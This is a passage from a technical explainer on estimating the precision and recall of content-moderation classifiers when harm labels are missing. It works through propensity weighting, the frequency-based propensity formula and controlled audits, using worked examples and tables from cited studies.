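precision at k = (1/k) · sum of Y over the top k categories

propensity-scored precision at k = (1/k) · sum of Ỹ/p over the top k categories

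Their example is Wikipedia's article on the Divine Comedy, which editors had placed in "Epic poems in Italian" but not in "Dante Alighieri". If a model's top three categories are these two and "Baseball", its true precision at 3 is 2/3, but the ordinary score is 1/3. If both correct categories have a propensity of 0.5, the recorded one counts double and the weighted score is 2/3. The editors might instead have recorded both, for a weighted score of 4/3, or neither, for a score of 0. If the two labels go missing independently, the average over these possibilities is 2/3.

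A weighted precision above 100% for one article is therefore normal. The average over thousands of articles should fall below 100% if the propensities are right. Jain, Prabhu and Varma suggest reporting a normalised version. Schultheis and colleagues point out that later papers do not always distinguish the normalised version from the unnormalised one.

A harm classifier usually applies a threshold to one category's score across many messages, whereas these models rank many categories for one article. The sum then runs over the flagged messages, and the number of flagged messages replaces k:

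weighted precision = (sum of Ỹ/p over flagged messages) / (number of flagged messages)

The evaluator knows the denominator in either case. A team that can read 500 messages a day could also keep the original form and score the classifier's 500 highest-ranked messages.

In the running example, 540 of the 800 flagged messages have harm labels and p⁺ is 0.9. The weighted count is 540/0.9 = 600, and 600/800 gives the true precision of 75%.

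### Recall has an unknown denominator

Recall also requires an estimate of the total number of harmful messages. The 40 labelled misses each have a propensity of 0.1, so together they count as 400. The estimated total is 600 + 400 = 1,000, and recall is 60%, down from 93.1% before the correction. The same two counts also correct the false-positive rate (to 200 of 999,000) and F1 (to 0.67).

The ratio of the two estimated counts can be biased even though each count is right on average. In an extreme case, there are only two harmful messages, one caught and one missed, with the same propensities of 0.9 and 0.1. True recall is 50%, but usually only the caught message gets a label, which makes estimated recall 100%. Over all outcomes with at least one label, the estimate averages 90%. This bias shrinks as labels accumulate, so statisticians call the estimate consistent rather than unbiased. In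 the running example, with 1,000 harmful messages, the bias is only about 0.2 percentage points.

Chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. If labels go missing independently, the number of labelled misses will be between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time, which puts estimated recall between 54% and 68%. The range is wider if labels arrive in clumps, for example when one user reports a whole thread.

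Jain, Prabhu and Varma avoid the problem in cases where someone can count the true labels without identifying them. For example, when Facebook suggests names for the people in a photo, software can count the faces even if nobody has named them. Moderation services rarely have a comparable count.

Weighting can also correct the comparison between the incumbent classifier and its challenger. Of the challenger's 390 labelled catches, 360 have a propensity of 0.9 because the incumbent flagged them too, and the other 30 have a propensity of 0.1. The weighted count is 360/0.9 + 30/0.1 = 700, which gives the correct values for the challenger's precision (87.5%) and recall (70%). However, nearly all of its advantage comes from 30 labels, each weighted by ten. The 12.5-point lead in precision has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the evidence that the challenger is better is only moderate.

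### Rare labels make the estimate unstable

For a harmful message, Ỹ/p has a variance of 1/p − 1, which is 0.11 when the propensity p is 0.9, 1 when it is 0.5 and 49 when it is 0.02. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (Schultheis and Babbar, 2021) likewise finds that variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/p when p is small. Jain, Prabhu and Varma's bound on the error grows with the largest weight in the data. To keep the bound unchanged when the largest weight rises from 2 to 50, an evaluator would need 625 times as many messages. The bound covers the worst case, so the number of messages needed in practice is usually lower.

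In the previous section's example, category A (explicit insults) has 900 harmful messages, each with a propensity of 0.5, and the classifier catches 855. Category B (grooming) has 100, each with a propensity of 0.02, and the classifier catches 10. On average, weighting recovers the correct counts in both categories, which give the true pooled recall of 86.5%.

But we expect only two labelled examples from B, each with a weight of 50. The table shows what happens as that number varies. It assumes that A's counts equal their averages and that every labelled example in B is a miss, since nine in ten are.

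| Labelled examples in B | Probability | Estimated harmful messages in B | Estimated pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 50 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 100 | 85.5% |
| 3 | 18% | 150 | 81.4% |
| 4 | 9% | 200 | 77.7% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 250 or more | 74.3% or less |

The first row is the most dangerous. There is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that no grooming message has a label. The evaluator then has no grooming examples to weight, so the estimate is about the same as it would be without any correction. The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem, because the evaluator computes it from the same labels. The evaluator would report a recall of 95%, plus or minus 1.4 points, when the true recall is 86.5%.

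Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but brings back much of the bias. With a cap of 10, B counts as 20 harmful messages on average instead of 100, and the estimate of pooled recall is about 93%. Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. One harmless message wrongly labelled as grooming would add 50 harmful messages to the estimate.

Engineers can use the same weights in training. A labelled message with a propensity of 0.1 represents ten harmful messages, nine of which are already in the data but treated as harmless. The corrected loss (the penalty that training minimises) counts ten harmful copies of the message and subtracts nine harmless ones. This subtraction can produce impossible probabilities. With a squared-error loss, for example, the corrected loss for this message is lowest when the classifier predicts a probability of 10.

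Schultheis and Babbar found that models trained on such losses can overfit badly to the chance selection of labelled examples. In some cases, this cancelled the benefit of the correction. In the journal version (2025), they conclude that such training needs stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

### Labels that go missing together

Every corrected score so far is a sum over individual labels or a ratio of two such sums. To compute these scores, the evaluator needs a propensity for each label but doesn't need to know whether labels such as hate and self-harm tend to go missing from the same message. The evaluator does need to know this for scores that combine the labels of a single message before averaging.

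If a post is hateful and also encourages self-harm, a classifier that flags it only for hate has a recall of 50% for that post, because it found one of the two categories that apply. Researchers in extreme classification often average this per-item recall over items. Dividing each label by its propensity does not correct the average, because the denominator of each post's recall is its number of true categories, which varies between posts.

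Schultheis and Babbar derived the exact correction for scores of this type, assuming that labels go missing independently. Their formula uses every subset of the recorded labels. Their example is like the post above, with two true labels that each have a propensity of 1/3.

| Labels on record | Probability | Ordinary recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only self-harm | 6/9 | 0% | 0% |
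| Only hate | 2/9 | 100% | 300% |
| Both | 1/9 | 50% | −150% |

The corrected values average 50%, the true recall, but none of them is close to it. Their standard deviation is 141 percentage points, more than the whole range of possible recall values. Schultheis and Babbar also prove that no other formula is unbiased for all possible data, so an evaluator can reduce this variance only by accepting some bias or finding more information.

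The correction also fails if the labels are not applied independently. Suppose a reviewer opens the post with probability 1/3 and then always applies both labels. Each label still has a propensity of 1/3, but the post now gets either both labels or neither, and the corrected recall averages −50%. This kind of dependence is likely in moderation, because a post that nobody opens is missing all its labels. A weighted count of hateful posts would still be correct on average.

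Without the independence assumption, the evaluator needs a probability for every combination of true and recorded labels. Schultheis and colleagues note that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categories. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, and each can be absent, present and recorded, or present but not recorded. That makes 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations, compared with 13 numbers if the evaluator uses one propensity per category.

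Even when labels go missing independently, the exact correction works only at fairly high propensities. Schultheis and Babbar tested it on 10,000 artificial items, each with a 10% chance of belonging to each of 100 categories. At medium propensities, the corrected recall was clearly more accurate than the ordinary one. At propensities below 0.4, the corrected recall varied too much, and the uncorrected recall was closest to the truth. On real datasets, they had to remove up to 1% of the items as outliers to get reasonable estimates, and they considered the method unusable on two others, Amazon-670K and EURLex-4K.

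Two common ways of scoring harm classifiers also depend on whether a post's labels tend to go missing together. One uses a merged "unsafe" label, which applies if any category does. If the two labels on the post above go missing independently, the chance of having at least one is 5/9, so the correct weight is 1.8. If they go missing together, the chance is 1/3 and the correct weight is 3. The other method, used in OpenAI's internal test, counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the labels under every policy.

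The table lists what an evaluator must know to correct each score by weighting. All the corrections also assume that no harm label is wrong and that every propensity is above zero.

| Score | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|
| Precision for one category, or precision at k | Propensities of the labelled examples among the flagged items |
| Recall, F1 or false-positive rate for one category | Propensities of all labelled examples, with enough labels for a stable ratio |
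| Total number of wrong category decisions | Propensities of all labelled examples |
| Precision or recall on a merged "unsafe" label | The chance that an unsafe message has at least one label |
| Recall per message, or a perfect match on all categories | How the labels of one message go missing together |

### Prevalence as a substitute for propensities

If every harmful message has the same chance of a label, the evaluator can use prevalence in place of the propensities. The uniform version of the running example has 580 labels, so if the evaluator knows from another source that 1,000 messages are harmful, the propensity must be 580 / 1,000 = 0.58. The formula from the previous section, precision = recall × prevalence / share flagged, does the same calculation in one step. Weighting cannot correct recall in this case, because a constant weight cancels out of the ratio.

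An error in the prevalence estimate changes the precision estimate by the same proportion. If the classifier's precision is 75%, it will seem to be 60% when the prevalence estimate is 20% too low, and 90% when the prevalence estimate is 20% too high.

Claesen and colleagues turn this uncertainty into upper and lower bounds. They rank all items by classifier score and note where the known positives fall. If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, the hidden ones should have a similar spread of scores, so a threshold that catches 60% of the known positives should also catch about 60% of the hidden ones. Resampling the known positives gives a margin of error for that percentage, and the evaluator can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible share of hidden positives. Known negatives narrowed the bounds only a little, which suggests that a record of messages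 reviewers had cleared would not add much here.

In the test that produced such close bounds, about 49% of the unlabelled items were positive. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at that level, but it would be ten times the prevalence in a stream where one message in a thousand is harmful.

Jain, White and Radivojac tested their formulas on twelve public datasets with complete labels. They kept up to 1,000 positive labels in each, hid the rest and repeated the experiment 50 times. They made each correction twice, once with the true prevalence and once with an estimate from AlphaMax, an algorithm that infers prevalence from the labelled and unlabelled items. The table shows results for the three datasets with the lowest prevalence and for one where positives are common. Each error is the average distance from the true area under the precision-recall curve.

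| Dataset | Prevalence among unlabelled items | True area | Error without correction | Error with true prevalence | Error with estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page blocks | 8.6% | 0.840 | 0.710 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| Landsat | 9.3% | 0.882 | 0.265 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Bank | 9.5% | 0.478 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.382 |
| Mushroom | 40.9% | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.004 | 0.056 |

The correction reduced the error on all twelve datasets when it used the true prevalence. When it used the estimated prevalence, it reduced the error on eleven but more than doubled it on Bank. The paper concludes that the corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate", but its results for Bank contradict this.

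The datasets in this experiment are also much easier than a message stream. Even where AlphaMax did best, its estimated proportions were off by about 0.6 percentage points on average, which is six times the prevalence in the running example. An operator would need a much better estimate, most likely from a random audit.

Jain, White and Radivojac also allow for wrong labels. If 5% of the messages labelled harmful are in fact harmless, a true recall of 60% will appear as 57%, and dividing by 0.95 approximately restores it. This correction assumes that the mislabelled messages are typical harmless ones, which the classifier almost never flags. In moderation, they are more likely to resemble harmful messages, as posts that quote slurs do. If the classifier flags most of them, the correction will overestimate recall.

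### When the chance of a label depends on content

The prevalence method fails if reviewers notice explicit threats more often than veiled ones. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) replace the constant propensity with one that depends on an item's attributes. They call this assumption "selected at random", and the constant case "selected completely at random". Despite its name, "selected at random" allows flagged messages to be more likely to get labels.

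Each labelled example now has its own weight, but the weights work as before. To score one classifier at one threshold, an evaluator needs only the average propensity among the harmful messages the classifier caught and the average among those it missed. Changing the threshold moves messages from one group to the other, so the averages change.

Bekker and colleagues also calculate the effect of using the wrong propensities. If the true propensity is p and the evaluator uses p̂, a harmful message counts on average as p/p̂ instead of 1. Guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high by the same factor, because using half the true propensity makes each message count twice, while using double makes it count as half. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has the right propensity for caught messages but not for missed ones. Estimated recall is 43% if they use 0.05 for the missed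 messages instead of 0.1, and 75% if they use 0.2.

The records alone are not enough to determine which value is right, so Bekker and colleagues also assume that the propensity depends on only some of the attributes the classifier uses. They then estimate the classifier and the propensities together.

They tested this on eight datasets by adding artificial attributes that controlled which positives got labels, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. Their classifiers ranked items significantly better than classifiers from two methods that assume a constant propensity. Treating all unlabelled items as negative also sometimes beat the constant-propensity methods, so correcting under a wrong assumption can give worse results than not correcting at all.

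The test favoured their method because the experimenters specified which attributes mattered. They describe the estimated propensities as very accurate on all datasets but one, with mean squared errors below 0.1 and often close to zero. But a mean squared error of 0.1 would mean that a typical estimate was off by about 0.3, which is half the range from 0.2 to 0.8. That may be good enough to train a classifier, but an evaluator who used 0.5 when the true propensity was 0.2 would count only 40% of the harm in that group.

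More recent work looks for extra information to replace such assumptions. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, argue that most methods for biased labelling, including one published by Teisseyre and colleagues in 2025, rely on strong assumptions about the data or the labelling, and that their performance drops drastically when these are wrong. Their own method requires a confidence value for each labelled positive, meaning the probability that an item with that content is positive. Confidence could come from agreement among several annotators or from another model. The propensity then follows from

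p(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | x) / P(Y = 1 | x)

where a model trained on the records estimates the numerator and the confidence value supplies the denominator.

The method had the best or nearly the best results on all eight datasets, but its advantage was often small. On images of handwritten digits, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.898, compared with 0.883 for a similar method that assumes uniform labelling. On one dataset with confidence values from human annotators, setting every value to 1 worked equally well. In the main experiments, the confidence values came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled items, twice as many as the training set contained. A moderation service with that many representative labels could use them to measure its errors directly instead.

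Kumagai and colleagues prove that training can find the best ranking as long as the confidence values are in the right order. But an evaluator who wants to know how much harm a classifier missed needs the actual probabilities, because they determine how many messages each label represents. The classifier's own scores are a particularly bad choice. If it gives a harmful message a very low score, the formula will overestimate that message's propensity and give too little weight to the kind of harm the classifier misses.

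## Estimating how likely a harmful example is to be labelled

Weighting corrects a score only if the propensities are right, and moderation records do not contain them. Researchers in extreme classification usually calculate them from the number of times each label occurs. This method needs no new data, but it is a poor way to estimate how much harm reviewers have missed.

### Propensity from label frequency

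Jain, Prabhu and Varma proposed the formula in the paper that introduced weighted scores to extreme classification:

p = 1 / (1 + C · (n + b)^(−a)), where C = (ln N − 1) · (b + 1)^a

Here n is the number of items that carry the label, N is the number of items in the dataset, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. The propensity is close to 1 for common labels and low for rare ones.

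For a harm category with 10 labels in 1,000,000 messages and the default constants, a = 0.55 and b = 1.5, C is 12.8 × 1.66 = 21.2 and (10 + 1.5)^0.55 is 3.83. This gives p = 1 / (1 + 21.2/3.83), or about 0.15. Each label therefore counts as 6.5 harmful messages, and the ten labels represent about 65.

The constants come from two datasets in which other information reveals some of the missing labels. Wikipedia's categories form a hierarchy, so an article in "1300 in Italy" should also be in "14th century in Italy". Jain, Prabhu and Varma found 10 articles in the broader category and another 45 that were only in its descendants, which gives a propensity of 10/55, or 0.18. They repeated this for every category with more than four descendants, averaged the results over groups of 20 categories with similar frequencies, and fitted the curve to the averages, which gave a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

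The Amazon task was to predict which products customers buy together. The researchers counted how many products customers had bought with a given item, and used the "also viewed" lists to estimate how many they could have bought with it. This gave a = 0.6 and b = 2.6. The defaults, meant for datasets without such information, are the averages of the Wikipedia and Amazon values.

When Schultheis and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia procedure, only about 40,000 of the 500,000 categories had enough descendants. About 300,000 had none, so the procedure could never detect when one of them was missing from an article. Individual categories were scattered widely around the curve. The estimates are only upper bounds, because an article can lack both a category and all of its descendants.

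That last problem would be much worse for harm labels. In a taxonomy with several levels, an operator could check how often messages labelled "bomb-making" also have the broader label "weapons", but this only measures omissions in messages that somebody has already labelled. Most labels are missing because nobody reviewed the message.

### The formula's answer depends on the size of the dataset

Suppose the operator replaces the dataset with ten copies of itself. The category now has 100 labels in 10,000,000 messages. Nothing about the labelling has changed, but the formula gives a propensity of 0.34 instead of 0.15. A hundred copies would give 0.61, and Schultheis and colleagues show that the value approaches 1 as the number of copies grows.

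If a service's traffic rises tenfold and reviewers keep finding the same share of the harm, the estimate falls from 65 harmful messages per million to 30. The constants therefore cannot describe a labelling process, so reusing them on a different dataset is hard to justify.

The formula also sets a minimum on the estimated propensity of any category with at least one label. For a category with a single label, (n + b)^a cancels against (b + 1)^a, which leaves p = 1 / ln N whatever the constants are. Further labels only raise p (for any positive a). With a million messages, the minimum is 7.2%. In the earlier example with explicit insults and grooming, the true propensity for grooming was 2%. From its two labels, the formula would estimate 23 grooming messages instead of 100. The estimate of pooled recall would fall from 94.6% to 92.5%, while the true value is 86.5%.

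On product data, the default approach errs in the opposite direction and sets propensities far too low. Schultheis and colleagues calculated a weighted precision of 326% for the top prediction of a classifier called PfastreXML on Amazon-670K, a dataset with 670,000 products as labels. True precision cannot exceed 100%, so the weights on its correct predictions must be at least 3.3 times too large on average. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the test set has about 153,000 items. On WikiLSHTC-325K, a Wikipedia dataset, weighted precision was 197%.

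Most readers never see scores above 100%, because researchers usually divide the score by the highest score any predictions could have achieved on the same records. Jain, Prabhu and Varma did this to make the results easier to interpret. It turns 326% into 29.9% and 197% into 31.2%. Both results look like ordinary precision scores, but neither estimates the share of predictions that are correct. The division also hides the scores above 100%, which are the clearest sign that the propensities are wrong.

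### A wrong propensity model can favour the worse classifier

Normalised scores might still be useful for choosing between classifiers, because dividing every classifier's score by the same number does not change their ranking. Schultheis and colleagues tested whether this works when the propensities are wrong. They hid labels in four datasets, once according to the frequency formula and once according to a power law, in which the propensity is (β · share of items with the label)^γ. They trained one classifier with each propensity model and scored both classifiers with each model. The table shows the results for AmazonCat, a dataset of Amazon products, measured by the precision of the top prediction.

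| Model that hid the labels | Model used in training | True precision | Weighted by frequency formula | Weighted by power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula | Frequency formula | 86.3% | 86.6% | 182.7% |
| Frequency formula | Power law | 78.9% | 79.4% | 389.4% |
| Power law | Frequency formula | 67.3% | 44.9% | 64.0% |
| Power law | Power law | 82.8% | 44.3% | 82.2% |

The four datasets give eight such pairs of classifiers. When the evaluator used the same model that had determined which labels were hidden, weighted precision was within about three points of the true value and ranked all eight pairs correctly. With the other model, it ranked six pairs incorrectly.

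An evaluator who sees a score of 389% can tell that something is wrong. The last two rows are more worrying because the frequency formula gives believable scores, 44.9% and 44.3%, but the classifier with the slightly higher score is actually 15 points worse.

### Measuring propensities with a controlled sample

A more reliable way to measure propensities is to ask people about items they did not choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard example, a set of song ratings called Yahoo R3. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service could join a study through a link in the player. After a short survey, each participant rated ten songs, with a 30-second clip of each. The songs were drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000, so each had a 1% chance of reaching a given participant.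 Of the 35,786 participants, the researchers mainly used data from 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs during normal listening.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that the process behind the random ratings is completely known, while the process behind the users' own choices is not. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs users chose to rate. People tend to rate songs they feel strongly about. Of those asked, 94% said they very often rate songs they love, compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. About 1,700 ratings appeared in both sets for the same person and song, and these agreed well, so the difference was not due to people changing their minds.

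Schultheis and colleagues turned the data into a missing-label problem by treating every rating of four or five stars as a true label. The propensity of a song is the share of listeners whose ordinary records show that they like it, divided by the share who actually like it. For example, suppose each participant had a 1% chance of receiving a particular song, and 0.2% of participants received it and liked it. Then about 20% of listeners like the song. If the ordinary records of 0.3% of listeners show that they like it, its propensity is 0.3/20, or 1.5%.

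The average propensity was also very low. The training records contained about four liked songs per listener, after the researchers set aside half of each person's likes as input for the classifier. The controlled sample implied that a typical listener would like 88 of the 1,000 songs.

The researchers then trained classifiers with several sets of propensities and tested them on the controlled sample.

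| Propensities used in training | True precision, top prediction | True precision, top five | Mean squared error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every weight is 1) | 60.8% | 51.2% | 1,664 |
| Frequency formula with default constants | 66.0% | 52.0% | 1,557 |
| Frequency formula fitted to the sample | 48.6% | 40.5% | 1,260 |
| Power law fitted to the sample | 63.5% | 50.5% | 513 |
| Flexible S-shaped curve fitted to the sample | 71.2% | 54.0% | 517 |
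| Measured separately for each song | 73.7% | 59.6% | (reference) |

The default formula improved the score for the top prediction by five points, which is only about two standard errors, and the score over the top five predictions by less than one point. Measured propensities improved the same scores by 13 and 8 points.

Fitting the frequency formula to the sample made it worse, probably because the lowest value it can give is too high. With about 12,000 listeners in the training set, the formula cannot go below 10.7% for a song with at least one label, while the average measured propensity was 4.5%. Schultheis and colleagues also attribute the failure to many of the true values being outside the formula's range.

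The last column matters most to an evaluator. The default formula's weights were almost as far from the truth as a weight of 1 for every song, yet the classifier trained with them was somewhat better. Jain, Prabhu and Varma similarly found on EUR-Lex, a standard benchmark, that training with deliberately wrong constants could still beat training without propensities. Weights can improve training if they push the classifier in the right direction, but scoring depends on their size. A better classifier is therefore not evidence that its propensities are accurate enough for scoring.

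### Rare harms are not necessarily neglected harms

The frequency formula assumes that people overlook rare labels more often than common ones. This is plausible on Wikipedia, where editors must think of a category before applying it. Moderators have other reasons to look for a harm, such as its severity, a legal duty or access to a good detector.

Suppose a million messages contain 12 bomb threats and 10,000 rude remarks. The service searches hard for threats and labels 10 of the 12, but it mostly ignores rudeness and labels 1,000 of the remarks. The true propensities are 83% for threats and 10% for rude remarks. The formula instead gives 15% and 68%, so the service would estimate 65 bomb threats and fewer than 1,500 rude remarks.

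Data from real platforms offer little support for the formula either. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and drew representative samples of 540,000. Three trained native speakers annotated each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone.

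Violent hate is less than a tenth as common as hate in general, so the formula would give it a lower propensity. Its removal rate was not detectably different, but the study had so few violent tweets that it could only have detected a large difference. The kind of harm mattered much more. With other factors held constant, Twitter removed scams 29 percentage points more often than neutral tweets and adult content 17 points more often, but its removal rates for violent and non-violent hate were not detectably different from the rate for neutral tweets.

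The formula also overestimates the overall propensity. The study estimates that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day, so about 46,000 (20%) were later removed. If each removal counts as a label, the default formula puts the propensity at about 92%, only because 46,000 is a large number. Even 20% is probably too high, because harmless tweets disappeared nearly as often as hateful ones, so many removals must have had nothing to do with hate.

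In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service applied to posts in 2025. The median delay between a post and its label was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", which suggests that software applies the "porn" labels and people apply the "rude" ones. The researchers also read 1,000 random posts and found that the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they considered harmful.

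That 22.2% is the moderation service's recall, and it is also the average labelling propensity for anyone who uses Bluesky's labels to test a different classifier. The default formula would give each of the three most common labels a propensity above 96%. It would imply only about 1% more harmful posts than labelled ones, but the researchers found 4.5 times as many as were labelled. Weighting would not fully correct these records even with the right propensities, because the researchers disagreed with 16% of the labels they checked.

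### Why the records alone cannot settle the question

The records alone are not enough to estimate propensity, the chance that a harmful message gets a label, because they give only the product of that chance and the chance that a message is harmful. Suppose 9% of the messages that mention a certain pill are labelled as drug sales. Perhaps 90% of the messages offer the pill for sale and reviewers label one in ten of those, or perhaps 10% do and reviewers label nine in ten. The records would look the same in both cases, but a classifier that flags none of these messages would miss nine times as much harm in the first case as in the second.

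*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in medical records, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may not have been diagnosed yet. Multiplying one of the two unknown functions by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the fit unchanged, and so does swapping the two functions, so more data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity.

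Joint learning estimates both the probability that a message is harmful and the probability that a harmful message is labelled, called the propensity. It needs an extra assumption to choose between the possible answers. One common assumption is that the propensity is constant within a category and that some kind of message in that category is always harmful. The labelled share of those messages then gives the propensity for the whole category. For example, if every message that combines a death threat with a home address is harmful, and a third of these messages are labelled, then the estimated propensity for all threats is a third. But such messages are the easiest to recognise, so this estimate will be too high for veiled threats. If some of the messages are jokes between friends, the estimate will instead tend to be too low.

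Another approach is to assume that the probability that an item is positive and the probability that a positive item gets a label are both logistic functions of the item's content. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022), which mentions unlawful content on social networks as an application, proves that under this assumption the records determine the two curves but not which is which. To tell them apart, the paper assumes that the content has a larger total effect on whether an item is positive than on whether it gets a label. This could easily be false for harm, because whether a threat is harmful may depend on subtle context, while whether it gets a label may depend on a few obvious keywords.

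Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer attributes than the harm does. This helps because all items that share those attributes have the same propensity. If the propensity depended only on language, for example, an evaluator could treat it as one constant for Polish messages and another for English ones. Each group would still need an assumption like the one about messages that are always harmful.

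Weng and Engelhard tested how much Bekker's method depends on choosing the right attributes. They simulated 4,000 patients with four attributes, two that determined who would develop a disease and two that determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. Half of the patients with the disease had no diagnosis by the end of the study. When the researchers specified which attributes affected diagnosis, Bekker's method reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, as good as a model trained on the true disease status. When they let both functions use all four attributes, the average area fell to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy gave 0.81. In the failed runs, the function meant to predict diagnosis had learned to predict the disease.

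A moderation service knows some attributes that affect whether anyone reads a message, such as its language, whether it is private and whether a user reported it. But whether a message is harmful and whether a reader recognises the harm both depend on the wording, so it is hard to justify leaving the wording out of the propensity attributes.

Time stamps can sometimes replace knowledge of which attributes matter. In the same simulation, a model without that knowledge scored 0.89 when it also used the time of each diagnosis. Bluesky publishes the times of its labels, so an evaluator could try something similar there. But the method works reliably only if the study lasts long enough for almost everyone with the disease to be diagnosed. A private threat that nobody reports may never get a label, however long the evaluator waits. New labels could therefore stop arriving while much of the harm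 remained unlabelled.

Joint learning did better on the Yahoo data than these problems might suggest. With one constant propensity per song and no access to the controlled sample, it reached a true precision of 68.1% for the top prediction. The default formula reached 66.0%, a difference within the margin of error, and measured propensities reached 73.7%. Schultheis and colleagues found that the estimated propensities followed the right trend but were too high, so an evaluator who used them would undercount missed harm.

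Another limitation of the frequency formula and this version of joint learning is that both produce only one propensity per category. In the running example, the formula gives the 580 labels a propensity of 0.61, which happens to be close to the true average of 0.58. But giving every label the same weight leaves recall at 93.1% and raises weighted precision to an impossible 111%.

### How much a wrong guess changes recall

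An evaluator who has to guess the propensities can at least report how much the estimated recall depends on the guess. In the running example, the records contain 540 labelled catches and 40 labelled misses, and the true propensities are p⁺ = 0.9 for caught messages and p⁻ = 0.1 for missed ones. The table shows the estimated recall for other values.

| Assumed p⁻ | Missed harmful messages | Recall if p⁺ = 0.7 | Recall if p⁺ = 0.9 | Recall if p⁺ = 1 |
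|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 49% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 66% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 79% | 75% | 73% |

The evaluator can rule out values of p⁺ below 0.675, because the 540 labelled catches would then imply more than 800 harmful messages among the 800 flagged. p⁻ has no comparable lower bound, and it affects recall more. Moving from the top row to the bottom row raises recall by 30 points or more, while varying p⁺ across almost its whole range changes recall by only 6 to 9 points.

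Errors in a propensity matter most when the propensity is small. *PUe* (2026), a paper on learning from biased labels, warns that the bias can become large when an incorrect propensity is close to zero. Lowering p⁺ from 0.90 to 0.89 raises the estimated number of catches by seven, while lowering p⁻ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the estimated number of misses by 2,000.

Starting from the recall that a decision requires and working out the p⁻ it implies can be more useful than estimating p⁻ directly. With p⁺ at 0.9, the estimated odds that the classifier catches a harmful message are 600 · p⁻ / 40, or 15 · p⁻. Recall is therefore above 50% only if p⁻ is above 6.7%, and above 80% only if p⁻ is above 27%. An operator claiming 80% recall has to argue that reviewers found more than a quarter of the harm that the classifier missed. People who know how the review queues work can judge that claim more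 easily than they can give an exact propensity.

### When an audit makes propensities unnecessary

A random sample of unflagged messages, checked for harm, gives a direct estimate of how much harm the classifier missed. The same sample can be used to measure p⁻ by counting how many of the harmful messages already had a label, but the direct estimate is usually more precise.

As in the earlier example, auditors who read a random tenth of the unflagged messages should find about 40 harmful ones. That gives an estimated recall of 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 52% to 68%. The propensity method instead uses the number of those 40 that already have a label, which should be about four. Four out of 40 gives a p⁻ of 0.1, but the 95% range is about 0.03 to 0.24, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. To measure p⁻ with a standard error of two percentage points, the auditors would need about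 225 harmful messages and would have to read some 560,000 unflagged messages to find them.

The Yahoo study could measure propensities with little labelling because its positives were common. A typical listener would like nearly 9% of the songs, so random requests soon produced many likes. In the running example, only one unflagged message in 2,500 is harmful, so random sampling would take about 2,500 labels on average to find each one.

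Singh and colleagues estimated the recall of Bluesky's moderation service directly, from 1,000 random posts, and got 22.2%. This estimate must be rather uncertain. The service labels about one post in a hundred, so perhaps ten of the 1,000 had a label. In that case, the 95% range would be about 13% to 36%.

Estimating propensities from an audit is still worthwhile if the operator wants to apply them to records outside the audit. For example, a service may have kept the classifier's verdicts and the reviewers' labels for last year's messages but deleted the text, so those messages can no longer be audited. Propensities from a current audit could correct the old scores if reviewers worked the same way last year. A new reporting button, a different review queue or an updated classifier could each have changed the propensities substantially since then.

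Propensities can also help with training and with deciding where to send reviewers. For training, the Yahoo results suggest that even rough values may be useful. For reviewers, if an audit finds that they had labelled most of the unflagged spam but almost none of the unflagged grooming, the operator knows that the grooming queue needs more people, even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

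## Harm categories with no labelled examples

Inverse-propensity weighting uses each labelled example to represent similar unlabelled ones. If a category has no labelled examples, every message in it has Ỹ = 0, so the category adds zero to the weighted count of harmful messages, whatever propensity the evaluator assumes.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages in the running example all fit the service's categories, and another 250 messages involve a harm that has no category. With correct propensities, weighting still estimates 1,000 harmful messages and a recall of 60%. Both estimates would be the same if there were no uncategorised harmful messages or 2,500 of them.

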